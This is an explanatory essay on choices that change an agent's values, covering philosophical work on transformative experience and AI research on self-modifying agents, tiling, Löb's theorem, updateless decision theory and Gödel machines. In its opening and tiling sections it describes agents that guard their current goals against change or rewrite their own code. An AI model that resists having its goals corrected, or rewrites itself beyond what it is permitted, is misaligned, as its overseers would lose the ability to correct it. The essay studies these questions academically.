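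The difference between an estimate and a goal matters most when the agent can predict a change to its values. Suppose a program values a meal at the grill at 8 and one at the noodle bar at 6, then learns that the noodle bar's new chef is so good that one visit would raise the 6 to a 9. If the numbers are its estimates of reward, it should go to the noodle bar at once. But if they are its goal, it should stay away, because after that visit it would stop going to the grill, which it now values more.

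## Which values should decide when a choice will change one's values?

People also face choices that will change what they care about. Someone who has a child or joins a religious order may end up with different priorities from the ones that guided the choice. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that, in her view, big decisions are hard to undo and change a person's core beliefs and desires, so that in a sense somebody else lives with the result.

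L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made the problem widely known. In its opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, you imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say a human can't know what it is like. They also have vampires' preferences now, so it isn't clear how much weight you should give their enthusiasm.

Paul calls an experience **epistemically transformative** if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned this any other way. She calls it **personally transformative** if it changes your core preferences or goals. Your first taste of durian, a pungent fruit, is only epistemically transformative. For many people, having a first child is both.

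Other people's reports can help with the first problem. If everyone who looks into a certain box enjoys it, it seems reasonable to look, even if nobody can describe what they saw. Paul replies that you would then be relying on other people's verdicts, while an authentic choice requires your own sense of what the experience would be like. She recommends deciding whether you want to discover who you will become. But that curiosity is one of your present values, and you may well lose it. Even someone who knew exactly how they would feel as a parent would have to decide whether to go by those feelings or by their present ones.

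### One choice under several rules

Suppose the diner, who loves long evenings out with friends, is thinking of training as a chef. They know that people who train usually come to care more about the craft than about free evenings. By their present values, the diner scores not training at 10 and training at 4. By the values they would have after training, they would score the same options at 3 and 12.

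In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines several rules for such choices and defends his own. The table applies the main rules to the diner, giving present and later values equal weight wherever a rule needs weights.

| Rule | Staying | Training | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use present values only | 10 | 4 | Stay |
| Judge each option by the values it would produce | 10 | 12 | Train |
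| Require approval from both sets of values | Approved by present values only | Approved by later values only | Neither |
| Average the two sets of values | 6.5 | 8 | Train |
| Pettigrew's average | 10 | 8 | Stay |

An agent that protects its current goals follows the rule in the top row. Pettigrew objects that such a rule can trap people in their current outlook.

Judging each option by the values it would produce has the opposite fault. Staying scores 10 by the diner's values, which would not change, and training scores 12 by the chef's, so the diner trains. The chef's score of 3 for staying is not counted because nobody with a chef's values would live that life. The philosopher Krister Bykvist argues in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to prudence. But Pettigrew thinks this rule makes it too easy to abandon what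 you care about. You hardly hold a value if you would drop it for any other that the world happens to satisfy slightly better.

Requiring approval from both sets of values doesn't settle the diner's choice, though it sounds safer. Neither option passes, so the diner needs a default, and if the default is to stay, present values alone are enough to rule out the change. The rule can also go wrong when both sets agree. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate sorbet, and hate chocolate slightly less, and then serves the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate to sorbet whichever pill you take, but you should obviously pick the menu with the sorbet, because you will love what you get.

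A weighted average lets both sets of values count. If w is the weight on present values, the two options score

staying: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

training: 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

These are equal when w is 0.6. The diner stays if present values get more weight than that, and trains if they get less.

Pettigrew's rule matches the plain average except that it scores each outcome only by the values that the person has at some time within it. If the diner stays, they never acquire a chef's values, so staying scores 10 whatever the weights are. Training still scores 12 − 8w, because the diner who chooses it has the present values now and the chef's values later. The two options are equal when w is 0.25. With weights between 0.25 and 0.6, the diner trains under the plain average and stays under Pettigrew's rule, purely because the plain average also scores staying by the chef's values, which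 the diner would never have if they stayed.

Pettigrew also allows past values to count. In one of his examples, a woman has given up years of time with friends to practise music and study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Then she loses interest in music and wants to study physics. She could not have got her university place without those sacrifices, so he thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier self's wish to be a musician. More generally, he follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in giving more weight to past and later selves closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or similar values.

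### Whether 12 is more than 10

Rules that compare a present score with a later one assume that a point means the same thing in both. The usual way of measuring someone's values does not guarantee this, because it starts by assigning arbitrary numbers to their worst and best outcomes, say 0 and 20. If they are indifferent between a third outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), the third outcome scores 12.

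Doubling the chef's scores to 6 and 24 would therefore represent the same values equally well, but it would raise the plain average's switching point from 0.6 to 0.75. Subtracting 5 from the original scores, to give −2 and 7, would leave that switching point at 0.6. But under the rule that judges training by the values it produces, training would now score 7, which is less than 10, so the diner would stay. Pettigrew shows that his own rule needs both a common unit and a common zero.

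One proposal is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who keeps imagining worse tortures would then raise his score for lemon ice cream, because it would be further from the bottom of his scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining yourself as each person in turn and ranking their situations together. Paul doubts that people can imagine being someone they have not yet become, which would make this method hardest to use when a choice will change one's values.

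Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in value. Suppose the trained chef judges that kitchen life has risen in value by as much as the gap they used to see between two other ways of living, and that this gap was 8 points on the old scale. Kitchen life then scores 4 + 8 = 12. If the chef similarly judges that staying has fallen by 7 points, staying scores 10 − 7 = 3. These two scores fix the whole scale.

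This depends on the chef remembering accurately how much the diner cared. The diner has to choose before training, so they must also guess what the chef would say or ask people who have already trained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research on how disabled people judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are difficult. It also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew treats your later self like another person with a vote.

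But a rough scale is sometimes enough. If the diner puts a weight of 0.9 on present values, the plain average favours staying unless the chef's scores should be more than six times as large. With a weight of 0.55, a small error in the scale could reverse the result.

### A pill and an education

Suppose a pill would make you content with cruelty, and an education would teach you to love string quartets, which now bore you. The diner's numbers could fit both cases. By your present values, staying the same scores 10 and changing scores 4. By your later values, the scores are 3 and 12. If you use your present values, or require both sets of values to favor a change, you refuse both the pill and the education. If you judge each option by the values it would produce, you accept both. A weighted average also treats them the same way if the weights are the same. So you can't use these numbers alone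 to justify accepting the education and refusing the pill.

One response is that the 4 for the education is a mistake. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because people generally want to enjoy their food, and someone who learns to like broccoli still wants that. Only the foods they enjoy have changed. Likewise, if you listen to music for enjoyment, learning to love quartets serves a value you already have.

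*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) distinguishes wants that are conditional on their own persistence from ideals, which are not. You may want to be married only if you will still want it once you are, but someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which they have stopped caring about honesty. Your taste for simple tunes is probably conditional, while your opposition to cruelty is not. This distinction explains many easy cases, but the choice still depends on present values, and the distinction doesn't help with an education that changes ideals. Pettigrew imagines a man who considers joking a waste of time and wishes he valued it slightly more. Without that wish, his present values would give him no reason to spend time with his funnier friends.

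Averaging the scores of your past, present and later selves can favor adapting to oppression over campaigning against it. Suppose a campaign would raise your score for your society from 2 to 6, while learning to like the oppression would eventually raise it to 18. If the three selves have equal weight, campaigning scores 6 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3. Pettigrew finds this kind of result intolerable. He considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, and he proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from your present ones.

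With these numbers, you adapt only if your later self has a weight above 1/4. But if that self scores the oppressive society at 402, a weight above 1/100 is enough, so the weight must fall quickly as the later values become more extreme. Distance also doesn't show whether the later values are better or worse. A cruel person considering an education in kindness would give little weight to the kind person they might become, just as you would give little weight to a cruel person you might become. The cruel person would presumably also use their own values to decide which values are impermissible.

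Asking whether you would be glad afterwards doesn't help, since the pill guarantees that you would be. Pettigrew discusses a woman with a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would be just as attached to a child she had later. The two later scores are therefore equal under Pettigrew's rule, so her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter.

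### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) looks at how a person acquires a new value. In an earlier essay, *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people pick up skills or habits that serve what they already value. Aspirants gain new values through their own work.

A student who aspires to love music goes to concerts partly for the sake of a love of music that she doesn't have yet, and she acquires it by going. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". Part of a proleptic reason appeals to the student as she is, such as admiration for her teacher, and part belongs to the listener she is trying to become. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book *Aspiration* explains that taking a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes isn't aspiration, because the smoker changes one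 desire for the sake of something else they already want.

The education differs from the pill because the student has some idea of what she is missing and can test that idea as she goes. If quartets still sound dull after two years, she can give up. The pill works in one step, whether or not there is anything in cruelty to appreciate.

But a recruit to a violent gang could also begin with a faint sense of what the older members admire, and work to admire it too. On Callard's account, the recruit would be aspiring to cruelty, while someone who took a pill to become kind would not be aspiring. Her account therefore describes how people can take part in changing their values, but it doesn't determine whether a change is for the better.

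The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* raises a different objection, that Callard's aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them, and so have no reason to do so. If the music student already enjoys concerts a little, she has an ordinary reason to go, and it is less clear that she also needs a special kind.

### Asking an ideal self

Another approach is to ask what you would want if you knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. A person who understood what the pill does would refuse it, and one who understood quartets might choose the education. This leaves open which version of you should do the reflecting, because, as Bykvist points out, what a fully informed person wants still depends on their character and personality. An informed version of you would refuse the pill, but an informed version of the person who has taken it might be glad,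 without being mistaken about the facts. He concludes that the two are not guaranteed to agree.

You could also require the ideal judge to have other traits, such as being calm and sympathetic. A sympathetic judge would reject the pill. But you probably included sympathy because you already value it, and someone content with cruelty could call sympathy a source of bias and leave it out. You would then have used your present values to pick a judge who approves of them. This objection is weaker when the requirement is that the judge have accurate information, since people with very different values can agree that someone has a fact wrong. So by reflecting you can discover that a change depends on a false belief, but you may not be able to settle a conflict between ideals.

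It is also hard to be fully informed about quartets without first learning to hear them. By the time you know what you gain from learning, you may already have the taste you were deciding whether to acquire.

### Discovering values

So far, we have assumed that people know their present values. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue that people often don't. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it", which suggests that they have beliefs about their values that can be wrong. On this view, the brain's reward signals are evidence about a person's values, much as observations are evidence for an agent that is uncertain about its utility function.

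Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it. The enjoyment is evidence that they value the dish. Then they find out that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate. When someone tells them that the dish is healthy, they raise the estimate again without any new feeling, because they already believe that they value health. Finally, they reflect that they would feel disgust at eating almost any insect. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the change it caused.

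The same reasoning applies to the education and the pill. If the education leads people to enjoy quartets mostly when they already value what quartets offer, then your enjoyment is evidence that you value it too. But if the pill makes everyone content with cruelty, whatever their values, then your contentment is not evidence of what you value, just as Roxanne's perfect record was not evidence that her fuel gauge was reliable. Enjoyment wouldn't be evidence either if it came from a course that taught everyone to love whatever was on the syllabus.

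This is the most promising way to tell the two apart, but it works only if the experience helps you discover something about your values that was already true beforehand. If the pill changed your values as well as your feelings, you would be right to conclude afterwards that you no longer minded cruelty, but you would learn this too late to use it in deciding whether to take the pill.

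## Can an agent trust the successor that an update will produce?

A diner who trains as a chef will make thousands of decisions about sauces and suppliers that they couldn't make well today, which is much of the point of training. The same is true of any update that makes a learner more capable. The realistic agent that refused to rewrite its chess goals could compare its own policy with a possible successor's after every observation, but only because it knew what the successor would do. An agent that can predict every move of a better chess player can already play as well as that player, so it has little to gain from becoming one.

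People often rely on decisions they can't predict. MIRI gives the example of a driver visiting a new city, who plans the route in advance and leaves the details to their later self. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff require theories of self-modification to satisfy the **Vingean principle**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that an agent must be able to approve a successor whose particular actions it can't predict. The agent therefore has to reason about how the successor makes decisions.

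A set of properties **tiles** if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in its later selves or successors, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues define trust similarly. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This kind of trust depends on which modifications are available.

A property rarely tiles (carries over from an agent to its successor) on its own. A diner who honestly logs every meal may keep the habit because they want accurate estimates, but then the wish for accuracy has to last too. Some sensible properties have no such support. For example, an agent might pick at random from the top 1 per cent of a trusted set of actions, because the highest-rated action is often one that it has badly overrated. MIRI points out that this agent has no special reason to build a successor that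 chooses the same way.

Demski and colleagues also use tiling to test theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory would gain by turning itself, before the prediction, into an agent that takes only the closed box, so the theory recommends its own replacement. Demski's essay *coherent care* (2026) quotes a reply to arguments of this kind by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. MacAskill holds that defecting can be the right act there even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with some shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set one of its decisions against another.

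### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe, meaning that it meets the agent's goal. The agent is thinking of building a successor that uses T and follows the same rule.

Write □P for "T proves P". The agent knows that if its successor takes action b, then □safe(b), because the successor acts only on proofs. To approve the successor, it also needs to know that b really is safe, so it has to prove

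□safe(b) → safe(b)

for every action b that the successor might take. This looks like the least an agent could believe about its own proof system. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can prove such a statement only when it can already prove the conclusion. **Löb's theorem** is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

So the agent can trust its successor's proof that b is safe only if the agent can prove that b is safe without the successor's help. This problem is called the **Löbian obstacle**. The agent would have to check every action in advance, which the Vingean principle was supposed to avoid. Adopting □P → P for every statement P wouldn't solve the problem, because P could be "1 = 2", and T would then prove that 1 = 2.

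The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Logicians can build sentences like this in any system that includes basic arithmetic. Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, T then proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □L → P.
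3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and it can therefore prove □L.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves P.

Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge was merely uninformative, but if a proof system like T proves that everything it proves is true, then T is inconsistent.

The same argument applies to other kinds of reasoning if sentences can refer to the reasoner and three assumptions hold: the reasoner accepts what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it believes whatever it has established, and it believes this about itself in general. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to the reasoner. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements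 that avoid the problem.

### Partial repairs

A stronger proof system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. An agent could therefore start with a strong system and approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker one, and that successor could do the same. But three levels of strength allow only two such handovers, and each agent can prove less than the one before, even though the updates are meant to be improvements.

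*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and every agent can prove at least a minimum fixed at the start. The paper also considers a successor that is not allowed to act and only supplies proofs to the original agent. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite the part of its code that takes actions.

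An agent could instead trust its successor without a proof, but this leads to the **procrastination paradox**. Suppose someone must book a table for a friend's birthday and can do it on any day. On Monday they reason that they don't need to book today, because tomorrow they will either book or leave it to a later self who will. On Tuesday they reason the same way. Their trust never leads to a contradiction, but they never book the table. According to MIRI, a theory of trust must avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

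The 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* describes a way to avoid the obstacle in a simple case. A program must say whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. Its designers want it to take the chocolate and to accept many successors, as long as every later program in the chain also takes the chocolate.

The natural definition is that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Suppose the program accepts Y when it can prove that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it must prove that

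□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y, and the Löbian obstacle prevents this. If Y refuses the chocolate, for example, then good(Y) is false, so the program would have to prove that T will never prove good(Y). An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving that T is consistent, which a consistent system like T can't do.

The post changes the definition. A program is now good* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor Y, there is a proof that Y is good*. The program accepts Y when it finds such a proof. To accept a copy of itself, it now needs to prove only that

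□good*(Y) → □good*(Y)

This is trivially true, so the program accepts its copy. It only had to prove that every successor it accepts will come with a proof, not that those proofs are right.

The definition of good* refers to itself, but one commenter realised that Löb's theorem makes all the definitions that fit it provably equivalent. The commenter had worried that there might be many such definitions, and that programs using different ones would distrust each other. The new program accepts everything the original would have accepted. It also accepts the original program, which the original could not do.

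However, T's proofs must be right for good* to guarantee that every later program takes the chocolate. A designer who trusts T can conclude that they all will, but the program itself can't. The program also can't approve a successor that accepts Y after proving only that a proof of good*(Y) exists, because it would have to derive □good*(Y) from □□good*(Y). The post's author calls the method brittle and notes that somebody had suggested the idea thirteen years earlier.

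### Expecting a good decision

An agent that maximises expected utility needs only to expect that its successor will do at least as well as the alternatives, not to prove that everything the successor does is safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so such an agent might avoid the obstacle.

The probabilities still have to be high enough over the whole chain. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of staying safe given that the previous one did, the chance that the first hundred all stay safe is only about 37 per cent. But if the risk is 1 per cent for the first successor and halves with each one after that, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the chain is. A commenter on the chocolate post suggested a condition of this kind. The post's author agreed that realistic cases would probably need one, but asked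 what reason an agent has to trust the probabilities.

Demski now prefers the probabilistic approach. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research programme, asked how important the Löbian obstacle was. Demski replied that he had lost interest in proving that every action is safe, and would rather prove that a system as a whole has certain properties and that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions. The reader wondered whether designers could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed. Demski doubted that they could be confident it would stay fixed, because an algorithm they don't fully understand might produce agents inside itself with their own views about self-improvement.

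Early work on probabilistic agents made self-prediction too easy. Researchers at MIRI developed "reflective oracles", mathematical devices that let an agent form consistent beliefs about agents like itself by allowing a computation to look up the output of any computation, including its own. No real computer can do this. Demski says that results based on reflective oracles do not address the Vingean problem, because it is easy to trust an agent when you can foresee everything it will do.

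**Logical induction**, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way for a computer to assign probabilities to statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, but only about a tenth of them are true. A simple trading program could then make money forever by selling shares in every one. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices in this example must therefore fall towards 0.1.

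The same pressure gives a logical inductor a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor kept giving statements a probability of 0.5 today, conditional on their price being 0.7 next year. A trader could exploit the difference over many such statements. Over time, the inductor therefore comes close to satisfying the reflection principle, even though it can't foresee its later prices.

This guarantee covers only the long run. A trader can still make a limited profit, so the inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, and it has no deadline for correcting them. It might make one of these mistakes when it decides whether to modify itself.

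Trusting later beliefs is also easier than trusting later actions. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for an agent that uses logical induction to choose its actions. In the long run, the agent stops expecting to gain by handing control for a fixed number of steps to a program whose actions it can quickly work out in advance. The proof lists those actions one by one, so it doesn't cover a successor that reacts to what it sees in ways the agent can't predict. It also assumes the agent can judge how well it would do if it had acted differently in the past, although it rarely gets evidence about actions it doesn't take.

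An agent can get this evidence by occasionally trying every action at random. Random trials also ensure that every action has a nonzero probability, which the agent needs to calculate the action's expected value conditional on taking it. But *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* found that the trials break the proof, which relies on the agent always choosing the best option. An agent that sometimes acts at random could expect to do better by removing the randomness.

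### Two theorems that assume too much

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove tiling theorems for the two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent judges choices by its original beliefs. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time, while a UDT 1.1 agent chooses a whole policy.

Some actions in the model change how the agent responds to particular observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them. The robot can copy any self-modifying policy without modifying itself, by pretending to make each change and then behaving as though it had made it.

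The first theorem assumes **Policy Fairness**, meaning that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour. An agent's utility may depend on whether it walks east, but not on which chip it runs on or how it thinks. The robot can therefore always do just as well by acting as if it had modified itself, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

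The assumption excludes some of the earlier problem cases, in which someone responds to what is inside the agent. One is the thief who stays away only from a robot that really values revenge, and another is the friend who rewards a diner's sincere change of mind. The theorem needs some assumption of this sort, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. The theorem also allows an agent to modify itself when it expects neither a gain nor a loss.

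Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another. The calculation is also far too large. With two possible responses to each of 40 observations, there are about a trillion policies to compare. A real agent has to do some of its thinking when it meets a situation, as UDT 1.0 does.

But UDT 1.0 can coordinate badly with itself, as when it presses the red button twice although pressing green twice would be better. Such an agent has a good reason to turn itself into one that uses UDT 1.1. The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called **Policy Coordination**. If some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, taken separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own response. The button case violates this assumption because pressing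 green twice is the better policy, but pressing green once looks worse.

Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is that the agent could behave the same way without modifying itself, and by Policy Coordination each step of that behaviour must look at least as good as what the agent does now. Demski and colleagues object that this proof nearly assumes its conclusion, since the agent trusts its decisions only because the theorem requires it to believe they are good.

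### Trusting a choice before making it

The third theorem is closer to the original problem because the agent knows how it will decide but not what it will decide. The theorem makes five assumptions about a UDT 1.0 agent that is choosing a response now and could force itself to give a particular response later.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification changes exactly one other response and can't force further modifications |
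| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects "whatever later response belongs to the best pair" to do at least as well as the best specific pair |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
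| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whichever response has the highest expected utility |

A "pair" here means one response now and one later, where the response now is not a self-modification. The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open:

value of forcing a particular response later

= value of pretending to force it and giving it anyway

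≤ value of the best specific pair

≤ value of the best response now, with whatever later response belongs to the best pair

= value of the best response now, with whatever later response the agent chooses

= value of the best response now

The first line uses Fine-Grained Fairness, and the second uses the definition of a maximum. The remaining three use Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, in that order. The agent therefore has no reason to force the later response.

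Faith in Joint Argmax is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose a chess program's estimates give it a 60 per cent chance of winning if it moves its knight next turn and 50 per cent if it moves its bishop. It will therefore choose the knight. But suppose the beliefs it uses to judge its plans don't yet include the result of this comparison, and give only a 70 per cent chance that it will choose the knight. It then expects its own choice to be worth

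0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

The program prefers to modify itself because forcing itself to move the knight looks better by 0.03. The assumption rules this out by requiring the program to expect at least 0.6 from its choice before it knows what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. Their agent has to value its later actions as well as if it could predict them, though it doesn't have to predict them.

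The theorem also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others developed a consistent way to do this, but no real computer could carry it out.

Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction too, since rewriting even a small part of a program usually changes its response to many situations. Demski and colleagues hope to relax it a good deal, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. A diner can order only noodles for a month and then judge the result. But if a change affects every later decision, the agent will never have seen all its consequences, so it can't learn from experience how good the change was.

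### An agent that is still thinking

A realistic theorem would have to cover agents that learn by thinking as well as by observing. Demski and colleagues would like to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, but a version Demski developed with Martín Soto in 2023 was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

One difficulty is that an updateless agent needs a response for everything it might observe, and if the agent learns by thinking, the observation has to include its entire set of beliefs. At any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all those probabilities is far longer than any of these, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for it.

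Eisenstat has proposed adding rules for these very long statements, so that each change of mind looks like conditionalising on the new set of beliefs. The agent's beliefs would then meet the averaging condition for learning. But an agent could meet these rules by being wrongly certain that its beliefs won't change, so the rules still leave out something important.

The agent also needs a good prior, meaning the beliefs it started with. In February 2026, Demski described this in *coherent care* as a drawback of updateless decision theory. Rival theories need only the agent's current beliefs (and, for causal decision theory, some information about causes). It isn't clear what prior a real agent should have, or which mathematical truths that prior should include. Demski suggests that an agent could keep its original beliefs alongside its current ones.

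*Understanding Trust* put self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumed that they always work as intended. In Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent instead assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, because a robot can damage its computer by driving into a rock, and an attempt to rewrite its own code can fail. Demski regards the new paper as an incremental improvement.

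*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later note by Ed, a mathematics PhD student, weakens the most troublesome assumption of the third theorem. The agent may undervalue its later choice by up to ε. This error doesn't grow in the proof, so the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. In the chess example, ε is 0.03.

Ed then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Under further assumptions, its average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero. One assumption is that the agent's current choice carries no information about its later ones. To see why this matters, suppose that option A is worth 0.9 if the agent later chooses X and 0.2 if it later chooses Y, while option B is worth 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. A is better in both cases. But if the agent thinks that choosing A means it will later choose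 Y, and choosing B means it will later choose X, then A looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8.

The agent can do without this assumption if it commits to keep trying every pair of responses, though less and less often. It can do this without making any permanent change. Because a modification can alter only one response, the agent can pretend to make the change and give the new response once, and Fine-Grained Fairness guarantees that the real modification would be worth the same. This answers part of the worry about learning from permanent changes, but only for changes small enough to try out in this way.

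Even then, an average error that shrinks to zero may not be enough. Suppose the agent badly overrates a self-modification, with an error of 1, in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and makes no errors in other rounds. After 1,000 rounds its average error is only 0.004, and after a million it is 0.000007. But the errors never stop, and if the agent can make a permanent change in any of those rounds, it may not get another chance to learn.

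## How can an update be tested without relying on the judgement it changes?

An agent that sometimes badly overrates permanent changes to itself needs a check that doesn't depend on its own estimates. It could require a proof that a change will help, undo changes that were followed by worse results, or try out the new version on unfamiliar tasks. Each of these checks still depends on assumptions that it doesn't test.

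### Waiting for a proof

The strictest check is the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine an ordinary program for acting in the world, which could be a standard reinforcement learner, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the machine's hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving a **target theorem** of the form

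utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

The rewrite can replace almost anything, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the code as it is" includes any rewrites the machine would find by searching further. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that would delete the proof searcher but raise earnings to 1.1 per step, for a total of 1,100. If it kept searching for 50 more steps, it would find a rewrite that earns 1.3 per step, for a total of 50 + 950 × 1.3 = 1,285. The target theorem is therefore false for the first rewrite. It would be true if that rewrite left the proof searcher alone, because the machine would then earn 1.1 per step while it kept searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for another.

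This test can accept a change, although it resembles the current-estimate test, which rejects every one. The machine's utility function ranks results, and a proof can show when the initial program is a poor way to get them. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial program begins with a very long set-up phase, in an environment where the best thing to do is to press a lever over and over. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing.

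Finding proofs is harder. The machine tries programs that write proofs, and gives each one time in proportion to a probability fixed at the start. If a program has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 1,000 steps, the search will reach its proof within about two million steps. But longer programs have much lower probabilities. A program with 20 instructions, each drawn from ten kinds, has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, so the search could take more than 10²⁰ steps to complete it.

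The proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. If one of them is the false claim that the chef at the grill never leaves, the machine can correctly prove that it should stop checking. The axioms include the utility function, so a mistake there carries over into every rewrite. The machine must also ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. This is a serious restriction because, by Löb's theorem, it can't in general prove that a successor's proofs in the same system are right.

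People adopt many improvements without proof, because they tried them and got better results. This counts against Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about the limits of proof, which is that people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful.

### Undoing changes that don't pay off

The **success-story algorithm** uses results instead of proofs. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, designed it for a learner that has a single life and never gets to start again. The learner keeps a running total of its reward. Whenever it changes its way of acting, it saves the old version on a stack, so that it can undo its changes in reverse order. From time to time it carries out a check:

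1. It works out its average reward per unit of time since its latest checkpoint.
2. It works out the same average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there isn't one.
3. If reward has come in faster since the latest checkpoint, it keeps its changes, adds a new checkpoint and stops.
4. Otherwise, it undoes everything it changed after the latest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint, and returns to step 1.

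If no checkpoints are left, it adds one and carries on. After each check, reward has come in faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it.

Suppose a diner checks every 100 days and adopts a new habit after each check.

| Days | New habit | Enjoyment per day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | Reading reviews | 1.5 | 250 |
| 201–300 | Eating only at new restaurants | 1.2 | 370 |

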